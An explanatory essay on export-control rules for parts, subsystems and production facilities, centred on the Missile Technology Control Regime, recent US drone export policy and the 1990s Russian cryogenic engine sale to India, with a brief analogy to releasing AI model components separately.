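# Export controls on parts, subsystems and kits, and what they suggest for releasing AI model components

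## How export control lists treat parts

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They apply mainly to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses, such as machine tools, lasers and computer chips. Each government keeps a control list of the items that need a license. If the list names only a finished weapon or machine, a buyer who cannot import it may still be able to import the parts and assemble them.

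Britain was already banning the export of machinery for making wool, silk, cotton and linen goods in the eighteenth century. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, recount how several prominent Americans tried to get round the bans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement. According to a notice in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, the statutes of George III covered any machine "used in or proper for" the cotton, steel and iron trades, "any part or parts" of such a machine, and any models or plans of it. Parliament evidently understood that people could export a machine as parts or plans.

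### Supplier regimes and national law

When one government controls an item alone, it achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country, and its own exporters lose the sale. Supplier states therefore coordinate through supplier regimes, which are informal agreements to control the same list of goods, each state through its own laws. The main regime during the Cold War was COCOM, the Coordinating Committee, which the United States and its major European allies set up in 1949 to restrict exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. By 1993 it had 17 members, who agreed that its East-West focus no longer made sense, and it ended on 31 March 1994.

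Thirty-three states founded COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996, according to its *Basic Documents* (2015). They aimed to promote openness and responsibility in transfers of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and so to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of them. Unlike COCOM, the Arrangement has no target country, and Russia was a founding member. It had 42 members in December 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

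The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is older and narrower. The G7 countries formed it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members extended that aim to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. According to the MTCR, it has 35 members and focuses on rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with the equipment, software and technology for them. Russia belongs to this regime too, but China belongs to neither.

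Neither regime can forbid an export. The MTCR describes itself as a political understanding that imposes no legal obligations, and it has no means of checking compliance. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision to allow or refuse a transfer is the "sole responsibility" of each state, and one state's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. Members mostly agree to share information with each other. A Wassenaar state must tell the other members within 60 days if it approves a sale of a sensitive dual-use item that is essentially identical to a sale that another member refused in the past three years. The MTCR goes a little further and requires a member to consult the state that refused before considering such a sale.

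A change to a regime's list does not bind exporters until a government copies it into its own national list, which can take most of a year. The Wassenaar states closed their 2025 review in Vienna on 4 December 2025. The European Commission adopted that year's changes the following September, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new list came out in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced in *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) that it expected the British regulations to take effect in early December.

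A regime's list becomes legally binding once it is copied into national or EU law. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) explains that EU member states must control everything in the annex that incorporates the regimes' decisions. Canada's national control list has a separate group for the missile regime's list. It also includes goods that Canada controls because of trade agreements, such as logs and peanut butter.

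National lists can also include controls that the regimes have not agreed. Both regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can hold up a change, and the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching agreement. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the EU's 2025 list addressed risks on which EU governments had agreed but the regimes had not.

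The United States controls exports through two systems. The State Department licenses weapons and other defense articles under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, whose control list is the Munitions List. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some less sensitive military items under the Export Administration Regulations, whose list is the Commerce Control List. Mondaq's *Overview & Structure of U.S. Export Controls* lists the statutes behind each system. Fergusson and colleagues explain that nearly every item of American origin is subject to the Commerce regulations, so the department can require a license for an unlisted product because of who is buying it or why.

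### Licenses and end-use controls

Licensing lets officials examine the buyer, the destination and the stated use before the goods leave. Licenses "are not bans", as the MTCR puts it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. The missile regime's Guidelines, reproduced in the MTCR (2017) handbook, set a strong presumption of denial for the most sensitive items. Governments may approve these exports only rarely, and only if the buyer's government gives binding undertakings and the exporting government takes responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only as stated.

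All of these rules apply only to listed items. A valve or a computer may be too ordinary to list but still help someone build a missile. End-use controls cover such goods by requiring a license based on what the exporter knows about the use or the user, whether or not the product is listed. The missile regime has required all its members to have an end-use control since 2003. Officials often call these "catch-all" controls, but that name fits some list entries for parts equally well, so "end-use control" is clearer.

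The American version for missiles, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, depends on what the exporter knows. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the Commerce regulations if the exporter knows that it will be used in the design, production, operation or repair of a rocket or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more in one of a listed group of countries. Knowledge here includes "reason to know", so it covers more than positive knowledge, as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge, points out. An exporter who knows that a part is for a rocket in one of those countries but cannot find out the rocket's range also needs a license.

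Commerce can also notify an exporter, orally if necessary, that sales to a particular customer require a license because they carry an unacceptable risk. Officials then review each application and refuse it if the export would make a "material contribution" to missile proliferation.

### A machine in three crates

Suppose a country requires a license only for computer-controlled milling machines that can cut turbine blades. The maker packs the bed and frame in one crate, the rotary table and spindle in another, and the electronic controller in a third. No crate contains a complete milling machine, so none needs a license, and the buyer's fitters bolt the pieces together in a week. The crates could also ship in different months or come from three different firms. A buyer who can cast a frame at home may want only the controller, and then a single crate is enough to defeat the control.

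An export control is too narrow if it names only the finished machine, or if it lists several parts but omits the one the buyer cannot make. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on sub-systems of semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

Controlling every part would solve that problem but create another. If every bolt in a fighter aircraft needs a license, officials spend their time reviewing bolts, and customers abroad buy theirs from someone else. The United States partly retreated from this approach in the 2010s, when the Obama administration moved parts and components it judged less sensitive from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56.2 percent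 between 2010 and 2018, while Commerce's rose by 54.6 percent. The combined caseload fell by nearly a third, from 104,133 to 71,294.

The total fell because a new exception let many exports go to low-risk countries without a license, so the drop does not mean that a third of the cases had been pointless. Most of the transferred items still needed a license for every destination except Canada unless an exception applied. The reform separated two decisions that the old system had combined: whether to control a part at all, and how hard to make it for a close ally to buy one.

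Any rule on parts has to steer between these errors, and four questions help to show how a given rule does it:

- Which parts does it cover?
- What links a part to the whole?
- What happens when a part sits inside something else?
- Who must know what?

The milling machine is a useful test because real lists contain similar machines. Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024) has an entry for machine tools that, according to the manufacturer's specification, "can be equipped with" electronic numerical control, so a machine is still covered if its controller is packed separately. Other entries cover rotary tables and tilting spindles specially designed for machine tools, and the software that lets a controller steer more than four axes at once, even if it is already inside a device.

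The drafters used a shorter method for hot isostatic presses, which compact metal or ceramic powder under heat and gas pressure. That entry covers the press "and specially designed components and accessories therefor". This is a catch-all parts entry, which controls every part with the required link to the machine without naming any. The drafters no longer have to guess which part a buyer will lack, but exporters have to work out for themselves whether what they make is covered.

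The scope of such an entry depends mostly on the phrase that links the part to the controlled item. "Specially designed" links them through the part's design, though its meaning has varied between regimes and over time. The missile regime also uses a broader phrase, "usable in", which covers any part that suits the purpose, whatever its maker intended. (Parliament's "proper for" meant much the same.) A standard bolt may be usable in a missile even if nobody designed it for one, so the choice of phrase largely determines whether a list covers too few parts or too many.

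The lists also differ in how they treat parts exported inside other products. Under the MTCR Guidelines, a system that contains one of the most sensitive items is treated as equally sensitive, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. By contrast, Canada's entry for machine-tool software does not apply to software exported with a machine outside that category of the list, provided the software is the minimum the machine needs to run.

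A list entry works even when the exporter knows nothing about the customer, because the maker of a listed rotary table needs a license whoever ordered it. An end-use control works only if somebody knows the purpose, and a firm with an order for one unlisted table has little reason to suspect that it is for a milling machine, let alone that the machine is for a missile factory. When three firms ship the three crates, only people in government may be able to see that the parts make a whole machine, which is presumably why Commerce has the power to warn exporters individually.

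### AI models in pieces

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from examples. It stores what it has learned as weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. A model component is any separately usable piece of a model or of the means of making one. Examples include an encoder, which turns images into numbers that a language model can process; an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves; and the code that ran the training. When developers publish components separately, a restriction on releasing complete models has the same gap as a license requirement for assembled milling machines, because a user can download the pieces from different publishers and join them. Restricting every component would close the gap but would also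 cover much ordinary software.

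## The Missile Technology Control Regime: complete subsystems controlled like complete missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) puts a missile's major subsystems in the same category as the missile itself. A rocket stage or guidance set exported on its own faces the same strong presumption of denial as a complete ballistic missile. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), dated 14 March 2024, lists the controlled items. The EU was still using that edition in November 2025, according to its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

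The Annex has twenty numbered items, three of them empty. Items 1 and 2 form Category I, and everything else is Category II, which governments judge case by case. A letter after the item number shows the kind of entry: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology (the know-how needed to develop, make or use something). Entry 1.D.2, for example, is the second software entry under Item 1.

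### Item 1: complete missiles, launchers and drones

Item 1 covers complete rockets and complete unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The rockets include ballistic missiles, space launchers and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments on short flights. The unmanned aircraft include cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. The regime does not cover manned aircraft, whatever their payload.

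A satellite launcher can be in Category I even if nobody meant it as a weapon, because much the same rocket could carry a warhead. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen describes treating launchers and missiles alike as a bedrock of Western opposition to the launcher programs of Iran and North Korea.

A seller might try to stay under the threshold by choosing which range and payload figures to advertise. Suppose the seller advertises a rocket that carries 350 kilograms for 380 kilometres. It might still reach 300 kilometres with 500 kilograms on board, which would put it in Item 1. A rocket that carries 700 kilograms for 220 kilometres might also reach 300 kilometres if its load were cut to 500 kilograms. The Annex therefore tells governments to consider the ability to trade range against payload when they review an application.

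The definition of range also prevents exporters from avoiding the controls by limiting how a system operates. Officials must use the maximum distance that the design allows with full tanks, and must ignore operating restrictions and the reach of radio links. For a drone, they count a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and height. A surveillance drone with enough fuel for 900 kilometres therefore has a range of 900 kilometres, even if it has to stay within 200 kilometres of its ground antenna. The payload of a ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle separates includes that vehicle, its guidance equipment and any decoys, so a 500-kilogram payload holds much less than 500 kilograms of explosive.

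Item 19, in Category II, covers complete systems that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload. It also covers some shorter-range drones that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, including crop-dusting drones.

### Item 2: the subsystems and their thresholds

Item 2 lists six kinds of complete subsystem. Each must be usable in an Item 1 missile, launcher or drone, and two must also meet a numerical threshold.

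| Subsystem | Threshold beyond being usable in an Item 1 system | Uses that can lower it to Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket stage | None | None |
| Re-entry vehicle | None | Payloads other than weapons |
| Rocket motor or engine | Total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | Small satellite engines, up to 1 kilonewton of thrust |
| Guidance set | Error of 3.33 percent of range or less | Missiles with a range under 300 km; manned aircraft |
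| Thrust vector control | None | Rockets outside Item 1 |
| Arming and fuzing mechanism | None | Systems outside Item 1 |

A stage is a section of a rocket with its own propulsion, which drops away when its propellant runs out. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. The entry for re-entry vehicles covers component parts more fully than the other entries do, and includes heat shields, heat sinks and electronics. Thrust vector control steers a rocket by redirecting its exhaust, for instance with a flexible nozzle or with vanes in the jet. The last entry covers the mechanisms that keep a warhead safe until launch and set it off at the target.

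Total impulse is thrust multiplied by the time for which the motor produces it. A motor that pushes with 110 kilonewtons for 10 seconds reaches the 1.1 million threshold, and so does one that pushes with 11 kilonewtons for 100 seconds. The figure is easier to picture as a weight of propellant. Engineers measure the efficiency of a propellant by its specific impulse, in seconds, and the quantities are related by

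total impulse = propellant mass × specific impulse × *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.80665 metres per second squared. At a specific impulse of 250 seconds, the threshold corresponds to

1,100,000 ÷ (250 × 9.80665) ≈ 449 kilograms of propellant.

A better propellant, with a specific impulse of 300 seconds, would reach the same threshold with about 374 kilograms. Item 20 covers smaller motors in Category II, down to 841,000 newton-seconds, or about 343 kilograms of propellant at 250 seconds. This intermediate grade therefore spans only about 100 kilograms of propellant.

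Total impulse is a suitable measure for a solid-fuel motor, which contains its propellant. A liquid-fuel engine runs for as long as its tanks supply propellant, so it has no total impulse of its own. The drafters therefore applied the threshold to the propulsion system that the engine is part of, or was designed or modified for, which means officials cannot classify a liquid-fuel engine by examining it alone.

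A guidance set works out a vehicle's position and speed and sends commands to correct its path. The Annex measures accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the payloads land. The threshold of 3.33 percent of range is 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres and 50 kilometres at 1,500. It covers guidance that most armies would consider poor. An error of 10 kilometres would make a conventional warhead almost useless against an airfield, but a nuclear warhead could still hit a large city.

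Individual gyroscopes and accelerometers are in Item 9, in Category II, and Item 3 lists motor cases, nozzles and stage-separation mechanisms. A buyer who cannot import a guidance set may still try to import the instruments and build one. The regime accepts some of this risk. It presumes denial for complete missiles and for large subsystems that a buyer could join with little work, but leaves smaller parts to case-by-case judgment.

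### End-use statements and quantity limits

Several of these subsystems have uses that the regime was not set up to prevent. A guidance set accurate enough for Item 2 may be meant for a fighter aircraft, and a re-entry vehicle may return a scientific capsule to Earth. A government can treat such an export as Category II if the maker designed the subsystem for one of the excepted uses, the buyer declares the purpose in an end-use statement, and the export is limited to a quantity that fits that purpose.

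The quantity limit lets officials check the statement. An air force with 40 aircraft might reasonably order 50 guidance sets, including spares. An order for 400 would suggest that the buyer plans to resell the sets or use them for something else. The same rules apply to small engines that move satellites between orbits or hold them in place.

Software for these subsystems can also drop to Category II, but the Annex requires only an end-use statement for it, not a quantity limit. The drafters presumably saw little point in limiting the number of copies when the buyer can make more. Rocket stages and large solid motors have no such exception, whatever the buyer promises.

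Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, the strong presumption of denial applies to any listed item, including one with a lower grade, and to any unlisted missile, if the government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### Three ways to link a part to a missile

Most of the Annex's entries for parts depend on one of three phrases, and the drafters defined each with an example.

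"Specially designed" is the narrowest term. It describes a part whose development gave it unique properties for a predetermined purpose. Equipment counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has "no other function or use". Likewise, a factory machine is specially designed to make a certain component only if it cannot make other kinds. United States law has given the phrase a different meaning since 2013.

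"Designed or modified" covers a part whose maker gave it properties that suit it to a particular application, even if it has other uses. The Annex's example is a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but could also handle corrosive fluids other than propellants.

"Usable in" is the broadest term, because a part only has to suit the purpose. The regime's example is a memory circuit built to military specifications, because any such circuit could work in a guidance system.

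A hypothetical pump illustrates how the three terms differ. A chemical equipment firm builds it to move nitric acid around a fertilizer plant, and a rocket maker finds that it can also feed acid to an engine as an oxidiser. The pump is then "usable in" a missile, but it is not "designed or modified" for one, because the firm never had missiles in mind. If the rocket maker orders a version with stronger bearings to survive launch and the firm supplies it, that version is "designed or modified" for a missile. It is still not "specially designed" for one, because it could also be used in the fertilizer plant. A pump would meet that definition only if it could do nothing except feed a rocket engine.

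All three phrases appear in the Annex's actual entry for such pumps. Entry 3.A.5 covers propellant control systems usable in Item 1 missiles, and specially designed components for them, if the maker designed or modified them to operate under strong vibration. Among pumps, it covers only those for liquid propellants that turn at 8,000 revolutions per minute or more, or deliver a pressure of at least 7 megapascals, about 70 times atmospheric pressure. If officials regard the strengthened acid pump as a component rather than a control system, it is not controlled on a literal reading, because it has another use. An exporter aware of the missile use would then still have to notify the authorities under the end-use control.

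The strict version of "specially designed" is easy to apply to something like a warhead fuze, but it works poorly for any part that the seller can also sell for another use. "Usable in" can cover too many parts, so the drafters often added technical limits to it. Item 14 covers analogue-to-digital converters usable in Item 1 missiles, but only if they also meet military specifications for ruggedness or satisfy a set of conditions on military use, temperature and construction. Entry 3.A.7 controls precision ball bearings by tolerance class and dimensions alone, with no requirement that they be designed for or usable in a missile.

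### Category I items inside other systems

A buyer who cannot import a guidance set might order a less sensitive rocket that contains one and take the set out. To prevent this, the Guidelines treat the rocket as Category I too, unless the set "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated".

Suppose a company sells a research rocket with a range of 250 kilometres, steered by a guidance set from a much larger ballistic missile. The rocket alone would fall below the Item 1 threshold, but the guidance set makes it Category I. Welding the compartment shut would not change this if a technician could cut it open without damaging the set. The word "duplicated" widens the rule further, because a buyer may be able to copy a part that it cannot extract. On a natural reading, the exception applies only when separation, removal and copying are all impossible, which an exporter would struggle to show for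 most mechanical parts.

By contrast, some Category II parts are easier to export when they are inside an ordinary vehicle. Exporters may ship listed jet engines as part of a manned aircraft, or in suitable numbers as replacement parts. They may ship listed propellant valves and pumps as part of a satellite. Without the engine exception, some light jets would need a missile license for their engines. Airliners would not, because the engine entry already excludes large engines certified for civil use.

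The United States applied similar reasoning to cheap drones in August 2026, although under its national security controls rather than its missile controls. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes a rule that relaxed controls on many short-endurance drones but kept stricter ones on those carrying certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems. Officials worried that an adversary could buy an inexpensive drone and remove the valuable equipment.

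### Factories

A government may approve exports of Category I items on "rare occasions", except for production facilities. Under the Guidelines, governments will not authorise the transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice". Van Diepen calls this the regime's only absolute prohibition.

The case for treating factories more severely than missiles is that a country that imports twenty missiles must go back to the supplier for more, while a country that imports the factory can make as many as it can pay for, sell them to others and ignore the supplier's objections. For exports that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the Guidelines also require the buyer's government to promise not to copy the items without consent, which would make little sense for a production line.

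The ban on production facilities is narrower than it appears, because the Annex defines a production facility as production equipment and specially designed software "integrated into installations" for development or production. A single mould, jig or test rig for a rocket stage is production equipment, which has its own entry in Item 2 and faces the strong presumption of denial but not the outright ban. A supplier might therefore sell the tools one at a time and the buyer could integrate them, which is the problem of the machine in crates applied to a factory.

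The facility must also be "specially designed", in the strict sense, for its Category I product. A plant whose machine tools could make either rocket cases or gas cylinders would seem to fall outside the ban. Other entries cover some of those tools. Item 3, for example, lists computer-controlled flow-forming machines, which shape metal into tubes and cones, in Category II if they can be used to make propulsion parts for Item 1 missiles.

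### Software that makes the parts work together

A buyer who collects an engine from one country, a guidance set from another and steering vanes from a third still needs software to coordinate them before the missile will fly. Entry 1.D.2 puts software in Category I if it is specially designed or modified to coordinate more than one subsystem of an Item 1 missile, launcher or drone. This is the Annex's most direct control on assembly from parts, because it covers the means of joining the parts, wherever the buyer got each one.

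The regime does not control manned aircraft, so a country can buy an old jet or a large civil plane without a missile license and try to turn it into a cruise missile. The plane already has an airframe, engine and fuel system, and lacks only a way to fly without a pilot. For an aircraft converted into an Item 1 drone, a note under the entry therefore includes software that connects the conversion equipment to the aircraft's own systems, and software that operates the aircraft unmanned. United States regulations also control the hardware, with an entry for equipment and components specially designed to convert a manned aircraft into a drone.

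Other entries also control integration. Item 10 lists design technology for combining an air vehicle's fuselage, propulsion and lifting surfaces, and for feeding flight-control, guidance and propulsion data into one management system. Item 16 controls certain simulation computers only when the seller supplies them with the listed modelling software.

The Annex has a large exemption for software and technology in the public domain, meaning anything made available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright does not count as such a restriction.

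### The United States and large drones

The rules for complete subsystems have stayed fairly stable, but the United States has changed how it treats large surveillance and attack drones, which are among the complete systems in Item 1. These drones can easily carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which puts them in the same category as ballistic missiles. Unlike a ballistic missile, though, a drone of this kind takes off from a runway, flies slowly and usually returns.

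American practice used to be stricter than the Guidelines required. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, writes in *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the United States had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even for close allies. According to Van Diepen, a former career nonproliferation official, the policy in force since 1993 traditionally prohibited all Category I exports to countries outside the regime.

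The United States first tried to change the rules by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces the effort to a paper that American officials presented to the other members in 2017. A March 2018 proposal would have moved drones below a certain maximum speed, along with their parts and components, to Category II without reclassifying cruise missiles. American officials revised it repeatedly to meet objections, but the 2024 Annex still has no speed criterion.

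On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the idea on its own, announcing that it would treat a selected group of Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones affected. The Biden administration kept the policy.

In January 2025, President Biden loosened the policy on missiles and launchers too. The White House promised more flexible case-by-case review of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls (*Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, 2025). The new policy still excluded "complete production facilities" with every capability needed to produce a Category I system independently. That wording may be narrower than the regime's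 own ban, which also covers a facility for a single subsystem. Van Diepen notes that Biden's memorandum kept the older policy of generally refusing to support Category I military missile programs in countries outside the regime.

WorldECR's *Trump orders overhaul of weapons export controls to fast-track foreign sales* (2025) reported that President Trump ordered a further review in April 2025. On 15 September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones.

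The Commerce Department, which licenses civil drone exports, moved more cautiously in 2026. The January interim rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), let exporters send some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to certain allies without an individual license. It excluded any drone that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. The bureau expected the rule to reduce license applications by only about 30 a year.

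The final rule of 13 August 2026 removed national security controls from most drones that can stay in the air for less than three hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security also removed those controls from some parts specially designed for these drones, because it judged that the parts offer no significant military or intelligence capability. Arnold & Porter explain that missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more. The rule also made an exception to individual licensing more widely available for some military drones going to close allies, but only below the threshold of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres.

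The Guidelines therefore still apply the presumption of denial equally to a Reaper and a ballistic missile. The United States has largely stopped applying it to large military drones, because the State Department now considers each sale under its general policy on conventional arms. The presumption remains for ballistic missiles and space launchers, but the memorandum of January 2025 expands the "rare occasions" on which it can be overcome. The line in Item 1 still has legal effect in Commerce's rules, where it determines which drones can use the new exception.

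### Arguments over the drone policy

Supporters of the change argue that the definition in Item 1 covers machines it was never meant to cover. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state at the time of the 2020 policy, defended it in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that many large drones meet the thresholds but pose nothing like the nuclear delivery threat the regime was created to address. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND, a policy research organization, played down the danger of countries turning drones into cruise missiles in reports from 2014 and 2018.

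They also argue that when the United States limits its exports, other countries take the market. In 2020 the White House complained that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and left allies with inferior equipment. An unnamed official told Reuters in 2025 that the new policy would keep the United States from ceding the drone market to Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Turkey is a member of the regime, however, so it is a weak example of competition from outside it.

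*Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (Embree and Fein, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, goes much further and urges Congress to remove most of the regime's limits from American law. It argues that China, Iran and Russia have spread the controlled items anyway, while the United States has only stopped itself from arming its friends. This is good evidence that the regime does not restrain those three governments, but weaker evidence about the other suppliers, or about how many more countries would have long-range missiles if every member had sold stages and guidance sets freely. The Congressional Research Service says the regime's standards are widely regarded as effective.

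Opponents worry mainly about precedent. Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to relax them later for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly use those too. The regime as a whole has not done so, but the American memorandum of January 2025 did extend flexibility to certain missiles. Van Diepen also objects that the United States has justified each step as a matter of national discretion. Any other member can claim the same discretion, and Russia might use it to help a friendly country's "space launcher".

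Drones could also spread chemical or biological agents, and that danger depends little on speed. The 2020 limit of 800 kilometres per hour therefore addressed only part of the original concern. Treating drones like fighter aircraft leaves even more to the judgment of the officials reviewing each sale.

The next dispute may be about production. CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* supports the 2025 memorandum partly because it should allow more licensed production of American systems in allied countries. Van Diepen expects exports of this kind to strengthen foreign competitors and eventually hurt the American missile, drone and launcher industries. If the product belongs in Category I, such projects will also fall under the ban on production facilities, and governments will have to decide how much of a factory they can share before it counts as a production facility.

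## Russian rocket engines for India and Chinese M-11 missiles for Pakistan

Two disputes in the 1990s tested the missile regime's rule on subsystems. In the first, the United States tried to stop a Russian agency from selling India rocket engines and the knowledge needed to build them. In the second, American officials took eight years to decide whether China had sold Pakistan complete missiles or only parts. Russia, India, China and Pakistan were outside the regime when the disputes began, so the United States relied on its own sanctions law.

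### Two grades of penalty

Congress passed the law in November 1990. It penalises a foreign company or agency that knowingly trades in items on the regime's list, if the items contribute to Category I missiles in a country outside the regime. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, so officials can act on a signed contract before anything ships. The penalties depend on which of the regime's two categories an item falls into. In the U.S. Code, *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* covers government contracts and weapons licenses, and *Missile proliferation control violations* covers licenses for dual-use goods.

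| What the foreign firm loses | If it traded a Category II item | If it traded a Category I item |
|---|---|---|
| United States government contracts | Those for missile equipment or technology | All |
| Weapons licenses | Those for missile equipment or technology | Those for everything on the Munitions List |
| Dual-use licenses | Those for missile equipment or technology | Those for everything controlled under the dual-use statute |
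| Duration | Two years | At least two years |

The President must also ban imports of the firm's products for at least two years if the trade "substantially contributed" to missile development or production in a country outside the regime.

The heavier grade of penalty fits the regime's logic, since a buyer of Category II parts still has most of the work to do. But the gap between the grades is wide, especially for a country with a state-owned arms industry. If officials cannot identify which government body is responsible, the law treats all of that government's activities affecting aircraft, electronics and space systems as a single offender.

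Officials cannot choose an intermediate penalty. They can only decide what the evidence proves, or ask the President to waive the sanctions on the ground that a waiver is essential to national security.

### The engine contract

A rocket that lifts heavy communications satellites needs an efficient upper stage. Cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, suit this job well but are hard to build. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for its planned Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle, and in January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad.

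The contract was worth about $350 million. It covered two engines and the technology to make more, according to FlightGlobal. The chairman of India's Space Commission, U. R. Rao, told the news agency PTI that Russia would build the first two engines, for delivery in 1995, and that ISRO would build the third and all later ones.

The engine easily qualified as a Category I subsystem. It produced 76 kilonewtons of thrust, so it would reach the regime's total-impulse threshold of 1.1 million newton-seconds after

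1,100,000 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 14.5 seconds,

and an upper-stage engine runs for several minutes.

Russia wavered under American pressure in the spring of 1992. President Yeltsin suspended the transfer on 18 April, Russia promised on 28 April to resume it, and on 5 May a senior Russian official, Gennady Burbulis, assured India that the contract stood, according to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*. The United States imposed sanctions on 11 May. They barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or winning American government contracts, according to the U.S. State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). These terms match the Category I grade plus the import ban, although the first engine was still three years from delivery.

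### Was it a missile engine?

India said that it wanted the engines to launch satellites, and there were strong technical reasons to believe it. The Wire points out that armed forces need missiles they can fire at short notice, whereas fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253°C, so a crew cannot fill the tanks and leave the missile ready. The first Soviet and American intercontinental missiles did use liquid oxygen, with kerosene, but both countries soon replaced them with missiles that could stay fuelled. India also had a better route to a long-range missile in the Agni, which had a solid-fuel first stage and had been test-flown in 1989.

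Russia offered to let "neutral international experts" examine the deal, presumably because it expected them to agree with India. Some Indians also suspected the United States of a commercial motive. The Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, in *How US sabotaged Indai's space programme* (2023), alleges that the United States had offered India the same technology at a much higher price.

Richard Boucher, the State Department's deputy spokesman, replied that the technology was "virtually identical, no matter what the purpose of it is" (Scherr, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*, 1992). Since nobody could separate peaceful uses from military ones, governments had to restrict the technology itself.

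This engine probably would not have made a good missile, and Boucher's reply did not show that it would. The reply was an argument for a simple rule. If suppliers make exceptions for unsuitable engines, they have to judge each engine and each buyer's intentions, and every buyer will say its rocket is for satellites. Some of the skills involved, such as making high-speed pumps and light tanks, could also help with other rockets. But the rule blocked a technology whose main use in India was almost certainly civilian.

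### The 1993 settlement

Russia gave way in the summer of 1993, mostly for money. Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space team in talks in Washington, told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that American goodwill would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from the Indian contract. According to the India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), Koptev added that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the launch market. His remark lends some support to the Indian suspicion, at least about Russia's motives.

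Russia told India it was invoking the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of events beyond its control. ISRO's annual report dates the formal suspension to October 1993, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

The revised deal gave India more engines than it had first ordered, but no right to the technology. According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, an Indian minister told parliament that Russia would sell four engines at first and three later, "without transfer of technology". Russia also agreed to supply two mock-up engines for ground tests.

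Each of the seven flight engines was still a Category I item, so the settlement is easier to understand as an application of the regime's stricter rule on production facilities. An upper-stage engine flies only once, so India could make seven launches before it needed more engines from Russia.

### Twenty years to build an engine

India had announced in July 1993 that it would develop its own cryogenic engine. It first launched the new rocket in 2001, with a Russian engine in the upper stage. ISRO first flew an Indian cryogenic stage in April 2010, but that flight failed. The first successful flight came in January 2014, two decades after the settlement.

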